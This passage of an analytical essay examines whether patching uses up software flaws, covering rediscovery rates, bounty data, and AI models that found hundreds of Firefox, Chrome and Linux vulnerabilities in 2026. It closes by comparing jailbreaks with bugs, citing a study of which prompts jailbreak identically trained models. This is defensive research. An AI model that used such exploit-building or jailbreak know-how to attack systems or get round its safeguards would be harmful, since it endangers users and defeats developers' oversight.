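Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long flaws last in products that keep changing. They gathered 5,914 entries for 11 open-source projects from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. The average was about four years overall, but about two in Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, and about seven in OpenSSL.

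Across all the projects, the average age of the flaws developers fixed rose by about 43 days each year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and the web server httpd. Firefox showed no rise, and several other projects had too little data or showed no trend.

The flaws being found could be getting older because the code is ageing and developers add flaws at least about as fast as they fix them. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is more likely than the hopeful explanation a Linux developer offered in 2010, that developers are fixing flaws faster than they add them. In that case few recent flaws would be left to find, and a growing share of the finds would be old. But if new flaws were becoming scarce, the distribution of ages should have changed shape. Instead it kept the same shape, with many young flaws and progressively fewer old ones, and stretched towards higher ages.

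The size of the increase also supports this conclusion. If nobody added flaws to a program, the flaws found each year would be about a year older than those found the year before. An increase of only 43 days means a steady supply of younger flaws is pulling the average down.

The oldest code shows some sign of depletion. The flaws that developers fixed were younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap widened over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that parts of the code may be maturing, so that searchers no longer find flaws there. The same pattern would appear if people stopped searching the oldest parts. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that search effort differs much between old and even older code, but they did not measure it.

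Developers began using modern fuzzing tools widely on open-source software in about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the fuzzers to find many old memory errors at first, briefly raising the average age of the errors found, and then to lower it by catching new errors quickly. They saw neither effect in Linux. The code that handles USB devices may show why. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in it in 2017 and another in 2019. A different team then used a new method to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

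The study probably understates what fuzzing achieved. One fuzzer alone had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never received a CVE entry, so they are not in the data. Still, the USB code suggests that a tool can stop finding flaws because it has reached its limit, while plenty remain for the next tool to find. The AI searches of 2026 tested this on a much larger scale.

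### Can software have infinitely many flaws?

Patching could never use up an unlimited stock of flaws, but Spring's argument from Rice's theorem doesn't show that any real program has one. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program is free of a particular kind of bug.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) present a program meant to prove that the world's software has infinitely many flaws. The program is 622 lines long, contains 11 ordinary vulnerabilities, and writes a new module with five more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, so with enough runs the total will exceed any given number. They count each vulnerability separately because CVE's rules give separate entries to flaws in separate components. Since the program is part of the world's software,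 they conclude that the world's total is infinite, and that this settles the dispute over whether flaws are dense or sparse.

One could object that Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos have only built a way to generate flaws. They reply that a count doesn't depend on where the flaws came from. That is correct, but it also means that we can't use their proof to estimate how many mistakes programmers make by accident. They say the proof does not imply that any individual piece of software has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and they accept that it may be possible to find and patch every flaw in a well-engineered program.

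Even their own program never has infinitely many flaws at one time. After 100 runs it has 511. The number grows only because the program keeps adding code, so it is an extreme case of a changing product and doesn't show how many flaws an unchanging one contains. A developer could also stop the growth by removing the part that writes new modules. Whether that single change fixes one flaw or infinitely many depends on the counting rule, as it did with the bookshop's chatbot.

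Even if a real program had infinitely many flaws, patching could make the remaining ones much harder to find. For example, a searcher might have a one-in-two chance of finding the easiest flaw in a given month, a one-in-four chance of finding the next, then one in eight, and so on forever. These chances add up to one, so the searcher finds one flaw a month on average. Once the developer has fixed the three easiest, infinitely many flaws remain, but the chances of finding them add up to only one eighth, so the searcher needs about eight months per flaw.

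Conversely, a fix can achieve almost nothing even when the stock of flaws is finite, as in Geer's example of six thousand flaws. Whether patching helps therefore depends on how the chance of discovery is spread across the flaws and whether developers are adding more easy-to-find ones, rather than on whether the total is finite. The proof doesn't cover the spread of discovery chances or the addition of new flaws.

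The total is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers use only a small share of publicly known flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates of roughly 3% to 6%. The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, compared with more than 200,000 in CVE.

Developers can also remove flaws without finding them one at a time. Google and Microsoft have each reported that about 70% of their security vulnerabilities come from errors in handling memory, which languages such as C and C++ permit. The language Rust prevents some of the most common memory errors in code that follows its safety rules. Rewriting a component this way removes those errors, including ones nobody has found, though logic errors can remain and the new code can introduce others.

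## How often do separate searchers find the same flaw, and do bounties show falling returns?

A patch prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. That depends on how many flaws there are and how often separate searchers find the same one. If two searchers almost never find the same flaw, a researcher who reports one protects hardly anybody, and the published fix may even help attackers.

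### When disclosure does more harm than good

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. If she tells the manufacturer, it releases a patch and a description of the flaw. Many users take months to install the patch, and in the meantime attackers who had never heard of the flaw can use it to break into their machines. C_pub is the cost of these intrusions, where "pub" stands for public exploitation.

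If she says nothing, the flaw may never do any harm. But an attacker may also find it and use it secretly with a few associates, at a cost of C_priv, until a victim notices and tells the manufacturer. The patch, the description and the public exploitation then follow as before, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average. Disclosure lowers the expected harm only if

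p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose public exploitation would cost $10 million and private exploitation $5 million. Disclosure then costs $10 million, and silence costs $15 million multiplied by p, so disclosure is better only if p is above two thirds. If private exploitation would cost $100 million, disclosure is better if p is above about 9%.

Rescorla expected private exploitation to be the smaller harm, because few attackers share the secret and, by one estimate he cited, it leaks after about a month. In that case p must be more than one half for disclosure to do net good, and he thought it was far lower. If searchers find flaws in random order and the supply is effectively unlimited, the chance that two find the same one is close to zero, and almost every disclosure does net harm. He admitted that people sometimes rediscover flaws, and suggested that a few flaws are obvious while many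 others are hardly ever found.

He argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, most people would rather bear a cost later than now. Using his most favourable estimate of depletion and discounting future costs by 3% a year, he found that disclosure reduced harm only if a flaw found by an attacker cost at least 12% more than one found by a friendly researcher. With a discount rate of 12%, it had to cost at least 52% more.

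All of this assumes that a patch reaches users slowly and reveals the flaw to attackers. Rescorla noted in a footnote that the calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without disclosing it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can often do so, by updating a classifier for every user at once and keeping the jailbreak secret. C_pub is then close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery can justify the fix, provided that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. This doesn't apply to copies of a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't patch them.

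### Counting duplicate reports

Ozment looked for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes thanked more than one person for reporting a flaw. Microsoft named at least one reporter for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, Ozment confirmed from public reports or emails that two or three people had reported the flaw independently. In one case, three people reported the same flaw within nine weeks.

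The true rate was probably higher. A second report counted only if it arrived before the patch, which usually took Microsoft less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every repeat. But Microsoft may also have treated two similar flaws as one, which would make the measured rate too high.

As Ozment concluded, this is enough to refute the assumption that rediscovery is negligible. But it isn't enough to satisfy Rescorla's inequality, because with p at 7.7%, private exploitation would have to do at least 12 times as much damage as public exploitation. However, p in the inequality is the chance that an attacker would ever find the flaw if nobody fixed it, and Ozment could only observe people who report flaws to Microsoft, and only until each flaw was patched.

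His explanation of why people find the same flaws matters more than the exact rate. Searchers use similar tools (more so now that many use the same few AI models), and they concentrate on the small part of a program that handles security. When someone finds a new type of flaw or a promising place to look, others follow. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. Because searchers don't pick flaws at random, they can still often find the same ones even when there are many to find.

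Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, repeated the count with far more data, mostly on serious flaws. Their first version included duplicates generated by Google's automated testing alone and repeat reports from the same person. Removing these in October 2017 lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. In the revised version, 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%) had at least one independent duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two duplicates, and OpenSSL's records name just one of the two discoverers of Heartbleed.

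Of the rediscoveries reported within a year, 68% of Chrome's and 64% of Android's came within a month of the first report. The Android records give only the calendar month, so some of Android's may have taken nearly two months. Patches also make rediscovery look more concentrated in the early months than it is, because people have little reason to report a flaw again after the developer has released a patch.

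### Why a private arsenal gives a lower rate

People who collect flaws for spying don't report them to the manufacturer, so bounty records can't show how often others find those flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits, which are working tools for attacking a system through a particular flaw. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, had obtained the data from a private group, and Ablon and Bogart believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold.

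Outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws in a typical one-year interval and 0.87% in a typical 90-day interval. When Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as a single interval, the figure was 40%. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group first found it.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the chance of discovery were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of the flaws became public each year, more than double the published rate. The study's use of one-year intervals may explain the gap, since a flaw that the group found midway through an interval had only six months to count as rediscovered. Outsiders can't check this without the data, which are closed. Risk Based Security, a company that catalogued software flaws, complained about the lack of access in a post now hosted by Flashpoint, another security company. It also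 published an open dataset on Microsoft flaws, partly to show how much the choice of data affects the answer. One flaw in that dataset had nine separate discoverers.

Herr and colleagues attributed most of the difference between their results and RAND's to differences in the data and the question studied. A bounty draws many people to the same product, often with the same tools, and they report whatever they find. An arsenal contains flaws chosen for their usefulness in attacks, and its owners may search in different places by different methods. They may also have kept mainly hard-to-find flaws, since easy ones soon stop working.

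The two studies also count different events. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported twice to the same developer. Ablon and Bogart counted private flaws that later became public, so if a second spy agency found one and kept quiet, that discovery would not appear in their figures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw) points out this omission because critics of secrecy worry most about hostile states that find the same flaws and keep them secret.

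The last column of the table takes each measured rate as p and shows how many times more harmful private exploitation must be than public exploitation for disclosure to reduce harm.

| Source | Period | Rediscovery rate | Required ratio of C_priv to C_pub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 90 days | 0.87% | 114 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 1 year | 5.76% | 16 |
| Ozment, Microsoft | Until the patch | 7.7% | 12 |
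| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Mostly until the patch | 10.8% | 8 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | Mostly until the patch | 21.9% | 4 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |

The required ratio depends heavily on the period, and the longest period is closest to what Rescorla's p means. His belief that private exploitation is brief also looks doubtful, because Ablon and Bogart's group kept its flaws secret for years rather than a month. An attacker who can do the same has much longer to cause harm. Nobody has good figures for that harm, so the measured rates can't settle whether disclosure is worthwhile. They do show that the chance of rediscovery is well above zero for the kind of flaws bounty hunters find.

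### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

If separate searchers often find the same flaw, it is probably easy to find. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* to test whether patching makes flaws harder to find. They collected 25,358 security reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox, and compared flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, with flaws in development releases, which mainly testers use. If testers find and fix the easy flaws during development, those that reach the public should be harder to rediscover.

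| | Chromium stable | Chromium development | Firefox stable | Firefox development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside people who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from report to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

The Firefox rates fit the prediction, but in Chromium people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often. Those releases also had about six and a half times as many outsiders reporting flaws, and the average patch took about six and a half times as long. Rediscovery only doubled despite the extra people and time, and Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases are harder to find in both browsers.

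That adjustment is rough, because the number of reporters leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. A better measure is the share of still-unpatched flaws that people rediscover in each week after the first report. That share was also lower for stable releases. This is decent evidence that finding and patching flaws during development makes the remaining ones harder to find, but it doesn't show how many remain.

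We can also use a rediscovery rate to estimate roughly how fast searchers deplete the stock of undiscovered flaws. Until a reported flaw is patched, a hunter who hasn't heard about it can still find it, just as they would an unreported one. In Chromium's stable releases, patches took 81 days on average, and in that time people rediscovered 8.6% of the reported flaws. If unreported flaws were just as easy to find, searchers would find about a third of them each year. Without new code, the stock would halve in less than two years, faster than even Rescorla's best case.

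The real figure must be lower, because the flaws already found tend to be the easy ones. The timing of duplicates supports this. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of rediscovery dropped steeply in the first few days after a report and then stayed low for a long time, even for unpatched flaws. We would expect this if a limited number of flaws are easy and the rest can stay hidden for years, as in the example with 20 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones. But it could also happen because several people examine the same new code at once. Herr and colleagues warned that researchers follow each other's work, so one person's success in a component attracts others to it.

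Rediscovery depends on rewards too. In both browsers, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others, perhaps because these pay the most. In figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, however, 16.9% of the most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. A high rediscovery rate may therefore mean that a flaw was easy to find or that many people were looking for it.

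Company staff and outside hunters also tend to find different flaws. In Chromium, reports from inside Google were most often about code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. The two groups' flaws also differed in severity and in the components affected. So when a developer's own staff stop finding flaws, outsiders will probably still find some.

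Attackers differ from both groups. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used. All 37 of the Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often used flaws in the XPConnect component, where bounty hunters reported relatively few. These numbers are small and cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Still, they suggest that the rate at which bounty hunters duplicate each other's findings is an imperfect guide to how often they find flaws that attackers would have found.

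### Why bounty hunters move on

If patching uses up the flaws that people can find, a bounty programme should gradually become less rewarding to search. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* with reward records from 35 public HackerOne programmes. Most programmes received a burst of reports in the first weeks. After that, weekly finds fell by about a quarter each time a programme's age doubled (roughly in proportion to t^(-0.4), where t is the time since launch).

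The decline was much steeper for an individual hunter. The chance of making a k-th find in the same programme fell as k^(-1.85), while the total reward up to that point rose as k^1.40. Between the first find and the tenth, the chance fell to about a seventieth of its initial value and the total reward rose 25-fold. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get the expected payoff, which fell by almost two thirds.

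Hunters did better if they moved between programmes. When Maillart and colleagues counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, the chance of a k-th find fell only as k^(-1.05) while the total reward rose as k^1.24, so the expected payoff grew by about half between the first find and the tenth. These calculations leave out the hunter's time, for which there were no data. Hunters seem to follow the incentive, since each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

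One explanation is that the programmes were running out of flaws. Another is that each hunter soon found all the flaws their particular skills could reveal. Either would make a hunter's finds decline in one programme and pick up again in the next, so we can't tell from the switching which is right.

The number of hunters gives a better test. If a programme is running out of flaws, extra hunters should increasingly find what others have already reported, so doubling the hunters should less than double the new finds. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme's total finds rose as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so twice as many hunters came with slightly more than twice as many finds. They concluded that each person contributes a limited number of finds and that a programme should keep recruiting new people.

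This supports the idea that hunters run out of ideas, but less strongly than it seems to. The comparison is between different programmes, and a company with more flaws or a larger website probably attracts more hunters. The data also include only rewards, so they probably leave out hunters who found only flaws that others had already reported, which usually earn nothing. If everyone in the data has at least one new find, the total number of finds will tend to rise with the number of hunters, even in a programme with few flaws left to find.

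Rewards rose over time as well. When a programme's finds doubled, its total payments rose about 2.4-fold, so the average payment per flaw rose by about 20%. The later flaws may have been harder to find, or they may have been more severe, since companies also pay more for severe flaws.

A cleaner test would take an old programme whose regular hunters have nearly stopped finding flaws, leave the software unchanged, and bring in new people with different skills. If the newcomers found many flaws, the regulars had run out of ideas. Staff and outsiders differed enough in the browser data that newcomers would probably find something, though some of their finds would be repeats. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the flaws that almost anyone can find run out first, and finding more then depends a good deal on who is looking. A bounty programme that has gone quiet, whether for software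 flaws or jailbreaks, is therefore weak evidence that a new attacker would find nothing.

### Falling returns when machines search

It is easier to see how returns fall as a search continues when the searchers are machines, because people can get bored or leave for a better-paid programme. Böhme and Falk ran fuzzers repeatedly on each program and recorded when they found each flaw or reached new code. They simulated doubling the number of machines by halving all the recorded times. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly and duplicate no work, so it somewhat overstates how well real machines would do.

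One set of tests used 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw. Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzer found roughly the same number of additional flaws in a fixed time. Each further flaw therefore took exponentially more computing power, although finding the same flaws again still took little.

This makes sense if some flaws are far harder to find than others. Suppose each flaw is half as likely to turn up in a day as the one before it. Twice as many machines would then find only about one more flaw in the same time, but they would find the easier ones twice as fast.

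That helps defenders who search before attackers do. In Böhme and Falk's example of the company with 2.5 million machines, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 100 times as many machines to find five critical flaws that the company had missed. The company keeps this advantage only while attackers use similar tools, because a different method can find flaws that the old one missed, as happened with the USB code in Linux.

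## What happened when AI models searched the same software in 2026?

In 2026, browser developers and outside researchers used language models to search code that people and fuzzers had been testing for many years. The models should have found few flaws if patching had removed nearly all of them, but many if earlier testers had removed only those their own methods could find. In the second case, a better model should have found still more.

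### Firefox from version 148 to version 159

Anthropic started with Firefox because it is complex and one of the best-tested open-source programs. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 4.6 first reproduced a high percentage of the browser's old, published flaws. The model may have seen those flaws in its training data, so the team then had it look for flaws that nobody had reported. After twenty minutes it found one in the component that runs JavaScript. In two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Twenty-two of the reports described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

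Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

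Older methods were still finding bugs too. Roughly 37 of the 423 came from fuzzing and similar techniques, and outsiders reported another 41, though some of them were probably using AI too. Each of these counts was higher than the number of bugs Mozilla had fixed in a typical month the year before. Developers may have kept adding flaws that fuzzers could find, or everybody may have been searching harder.

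OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated November 5, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all rated high severity by Mozilla. It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. Some of the fixes apparently went into Firefox 159, released on October 27. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 167 fixes in that version, so the last two rows of the table probably overlap.

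| Release or announcement | Searcher | Flaws | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Firefox 150, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 (66%) |
| Firefox 159, October | All searchers | 167 | 108 (65%) |
| OpenAI, November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 (100%) |

The share of high-severity flaws in Firefox 159 was almost the same as in the two Claude searches, so the flaws left for October included serious ones. The 271 vulnerabilities don't each give an attacker control of a computer. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, and attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get out of it. Mozilla also rates severity from the way the program crashes, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack.

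More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort. By November, security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering work, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, thinks AI is moving just fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them.

### Can defenders find them all?

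In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the announcement that went with Firefox 150, the company claimed that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.)

Mozilla argues that Firefox's design limits how strange its bugs can be, because people divide the browser into modules so that others can check each part. Mythos Preview had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Mozilla knew of no kind of bug that humans could find and the model couldn't. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of skilled human work finding one flaw that the defenders' machines had missed. If machines can find whatever people can, defenders can find the same flaws cheaply and the advantage disappears.

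The weak point in the argument is that a model able to find every kind of bug may still miss individual bugs, just as a proofreader who can recognise every kind of misprint will still miss some in a long book. A second proofreader will usually find a few more. Mozilla could compare the model only with bugs that somebody had already found, so a bug that neither people nor the model could find would not have counted against the claim. Even if the number of bugs is finite, it can be too large for patching to remove them all, as in Geer's example.

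Mozilla was more cautious two weeks later. It wrote that it had not yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox, and that its scans were largely limited to files and functions that staff and automated signals had identified. In a footnote to the original announcement, it had also acknowledged that AI-assisted development could make code too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might get harder to find as fast as the searchers improve.

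### Old flaws or new code?

Finding another 81 serious flaws after April doesn't refute Mozilla's claim if developers added those flaws after April. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, and nobody appears to have published when these 81 were added.

The flaws from the spring are better documented, because Mozilla made an exception and made a dozen of the reports public. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. A third was in code that Mozilla's own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. These reports show that some flaws had survived many years of searching by people and fuzzers. But Mozilla admits that it chose them somewhat arbitrarily, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 271 flaws were old.

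A rough calculation suggests that many of the autumn flaws were old too. If Firefox's developers had been adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them in 2025, at 20 to 30 a month, they would have added 120 to 180 in the six months from late April to late October. But Mozilla listed 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September (Antipov, 2026, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*) and fixed 167 more in Firefox 159, a total of 243 without counting any other release. Unless developers were adding flaws much faster than before, new code can't account for all of them.

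If so, the April search missed flaws that were already there. Mythos Preview may have been unable to find them, or nobody may have pointed it at the right files. The difference matters for Mozilla's hopes, because more computing time would fix the second problem but perhaps not the first.

It is hard to tell whether the supply of bugs fell between April and October. The official list for Firefox 150 has 41 entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, but three of them were bundles that held 316 bugs in total. If each of the other 38 was a single bug, Firefox 150 fixed about 354. Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate entry for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, and the list for Firefox 159 has 167 entries. That is a fall of more than half, but it overstates the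 decline because Firefox has released new versions more often since September, so each one covers less time.

Geer's frog-pond method gives a hopeful but unreliable estimate of how many flaws remain. It assumes that both hunts involve the same skill and effort, but these hunts used different models, which their developers used in different ways. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws and GPT-6 Cyber found 81. Treating these as equal hunts gives 180² / (180 − 81), or about 327 flaws at the start, of which 66 would be left. In April, when the number found had just risen from 14 to 180, the method would have given no estimate, because it requires the second hunt to find fewer flaws than the first.

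Chrome had already been through several rounds of AI-assisted searching. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how its security team used language models to improve fuzzing in 2023, and how in 2025 an AI agent called Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. Early in 2026 the team built a new system around Google's Gemini model and ran it on much more of the code. It found a way out of the sandbox that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. In June, Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities, according to 何. The earlier AI searches had clearly left flaws that a better system could find, although part of the rise in fixes must come from searching more of the browser.

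There are faint signs that the number of fixes later declined. Security NEXT also listed a late-October Chrome update with 52 fixes. Chrome now ships updates every week, so 52 fixes in each would come to about 225 a month, roughly half of June's record. But a single update is weak evidence, and the team may have been searching less.

### The same bug on the same day

Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished on April 3, he wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year this rose to about ten a week, and the whole increase was worthless AI-generated text. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. Every day, two people also reported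 the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

At least one duplicate a day among five to ten reports means that at least 10% to 20% of reports were duplicates. Bounty hunters' rediscovery rates for Chrome and Android were similar, but those duplicates could arrive at any time until the patch, which often took months. On the Linux list, duplicates arrived almost at once. In the message *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), another leading kernel developer, puts the interval at a few days, less time than it takes to get a fix merged.

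By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he blamed different people finding the same things with the same tools. New kernel documentation warned that several researchers using these tools often find the same bug on the same day, and that most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs that the senders mistook for security flaws. Most reports can still be correct, as Tarreau remarked, but this means that many of the duplicates were not vulnerabilities.

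Two searchers may keep finding the same bugs in Linux because few are left, which is the usual reason for such overlap, or because similar tools lead them to the same ones even when there are plenty. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, and two people using unrelated methods each find 100 at random. On average, they will have one flaw in common. If they instead use the same AI model, which can find only 200 of the 10,000, and each again finds 100, they will share about 50. Capture-recapture then gives a total of 100 × 100 / 50, or 200 flaws. That is how many the model can find, but the program has fifty times as many.

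In the earlier example with 20 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones, every searcher found the same flaws easy. With AI models, a flaw may be easy for one model and almost impossible for another, so a high rate of duplicates among people who use the same model is weak evidence of what other searchers would find. However, Tarreau mentioned that the duplicates might come from slightly different tools, which is some evidence that a few bugs are easy for several of them.

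Timing and hints add to the overlap. When a new model comes out, many people probably run it on the same important programs in the same week, and they tend to give it similar instructions. Mozilla's instructions, for example, amounted to telling the model that a certain part of the code had a bug and asking it to find the bug and build a test.

Even a rumour about a flaw can be enough for someone using AI to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw once he knew roughly what it was about, before the public patch was available. Something similar happened in October with PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, in which several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found a critical flaw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team heard on a Friday that something was coming and found the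 flaw that night. Finds like these aren't independent, but they show how quickly an attacker could find a flaw after hearing a little about it.

This changes the result of Rescorla's calculation, because p, the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, may now be high for any flaw that a widely available model can find. If p is 90%, disclosure lowers the expected harm as long as secret exploitation would do more than a ninth as much damage as public exploitation. Torvalds also thought others could easily find such flaws, and wrote that bugs found by AI are practically by definition not secret.

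Disclosure has also become more dangerous. In tests for the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that AI can turn published fixes into attacks before users receive them. A high p is therefore a reason to fix a flaw, but also to get the fix to users quickly and reveal as little as possible until then.

### Used up for one searcher but not for the next

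One searcher may find many flaws in code where another can find almost no more. The 20-year-old flaw in Firefox went unfound through two decades of human searching and fuzzing, and it turned up in 2026 because the searcher had changed. A claim that patching has left few flaws to find in a program therefore needs to specify who would be searching and with how much effort.

This isn't necessarily bad for defenders. If a stronger model can find everything that weaker ones can, a developer who fixes whatever it finds is also protected against attackers who have only the weaker ones. Anthropic was aiming for this kind of head start when it restricted Mythos Preview to 12 named partners and roughly 40 other organisations, but The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address. Even without such leaks, the lead lasts only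 until attackers get a better model, or one that is no better overall but finds different flaws.

Nobody seems to have published how much the flaws found by the leading models overlap. GPT-6 Cyber couldn't rediscover the 271 flaws in an up-to-date Firefox because Mozilla had already fixed them. A fairer test would run both models on the version before those fixes, with the same budget, and compare the two lists. A large overlap would support Mozilla's view that the number of flaws is limited and defenders are getting closer to finding them all, while a small one would suggest that each new model finds another part of a much larger set. Testers would have to make sure neither model had seen the fixes in training, a problem Anthropic ran into with the old Firefox flaws.

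What an attacker can do with a flaw also depends on which model they use. In early 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 turn the flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks. It succeeded with two, and only after they had switched off some of the browser's protections. They concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but doubted it would last. By November, GPT-6 Cyber could build working attacks for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same setup. The two experiments used different software, but the Linux results alone show that the newer model could exploit many flaws that the older one could not.

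A defence prompted by human researchers' attacks can also stop AI models. In recent years, several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those templates in the browser's privileged process, instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the 2026 searches, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed.

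## Why might jailbreaks be more plentiful than software bugs?

Mozilla could close that route to every attacker at once because its engineers knew which part of the browser allowed it and could change that part. Language model developers can rarely do this, which is the main reason to think jailbreaks are harder to use up than software bugs.

Billions of different inputs can trigger a single software bug, just as many wordings can draw the same forbidden answer from a language model. The inputs that trigger the bug all pass through the same few faulty lines of code, so one correction stops them all. Nobody can point to equivalent lines in a language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and the same numbers also produce its harmless answers. A jailbreak is better pictured as a region of possible inputs where the learned behaviour goes wrong.

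No rule specifies exactly what a model should refuse, so developers have to use judgement. By contrast, code that writes outside its allotted memory is wrong whatever the program is for.

A programmer can also remove a bug exactly, while further training only changes how likely a model is to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each small model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The copies were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be perfect agreement). But of the prompts that got past one copy at least nine times in ten, only 75% did so with the other. Some of that difference is luck, since they tried each prompt only 20 times per model. Still, reordering the examples seems to have slightly changed which prompts work reliably.

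A programmer can usually confirm that a particular bug is gone, while a developer who retrains a model can only test a sample of the inputs that might still jailbreak it. Software specifications also have gaps, though, and patches can introduce new flaws.

### Where safety training falls short

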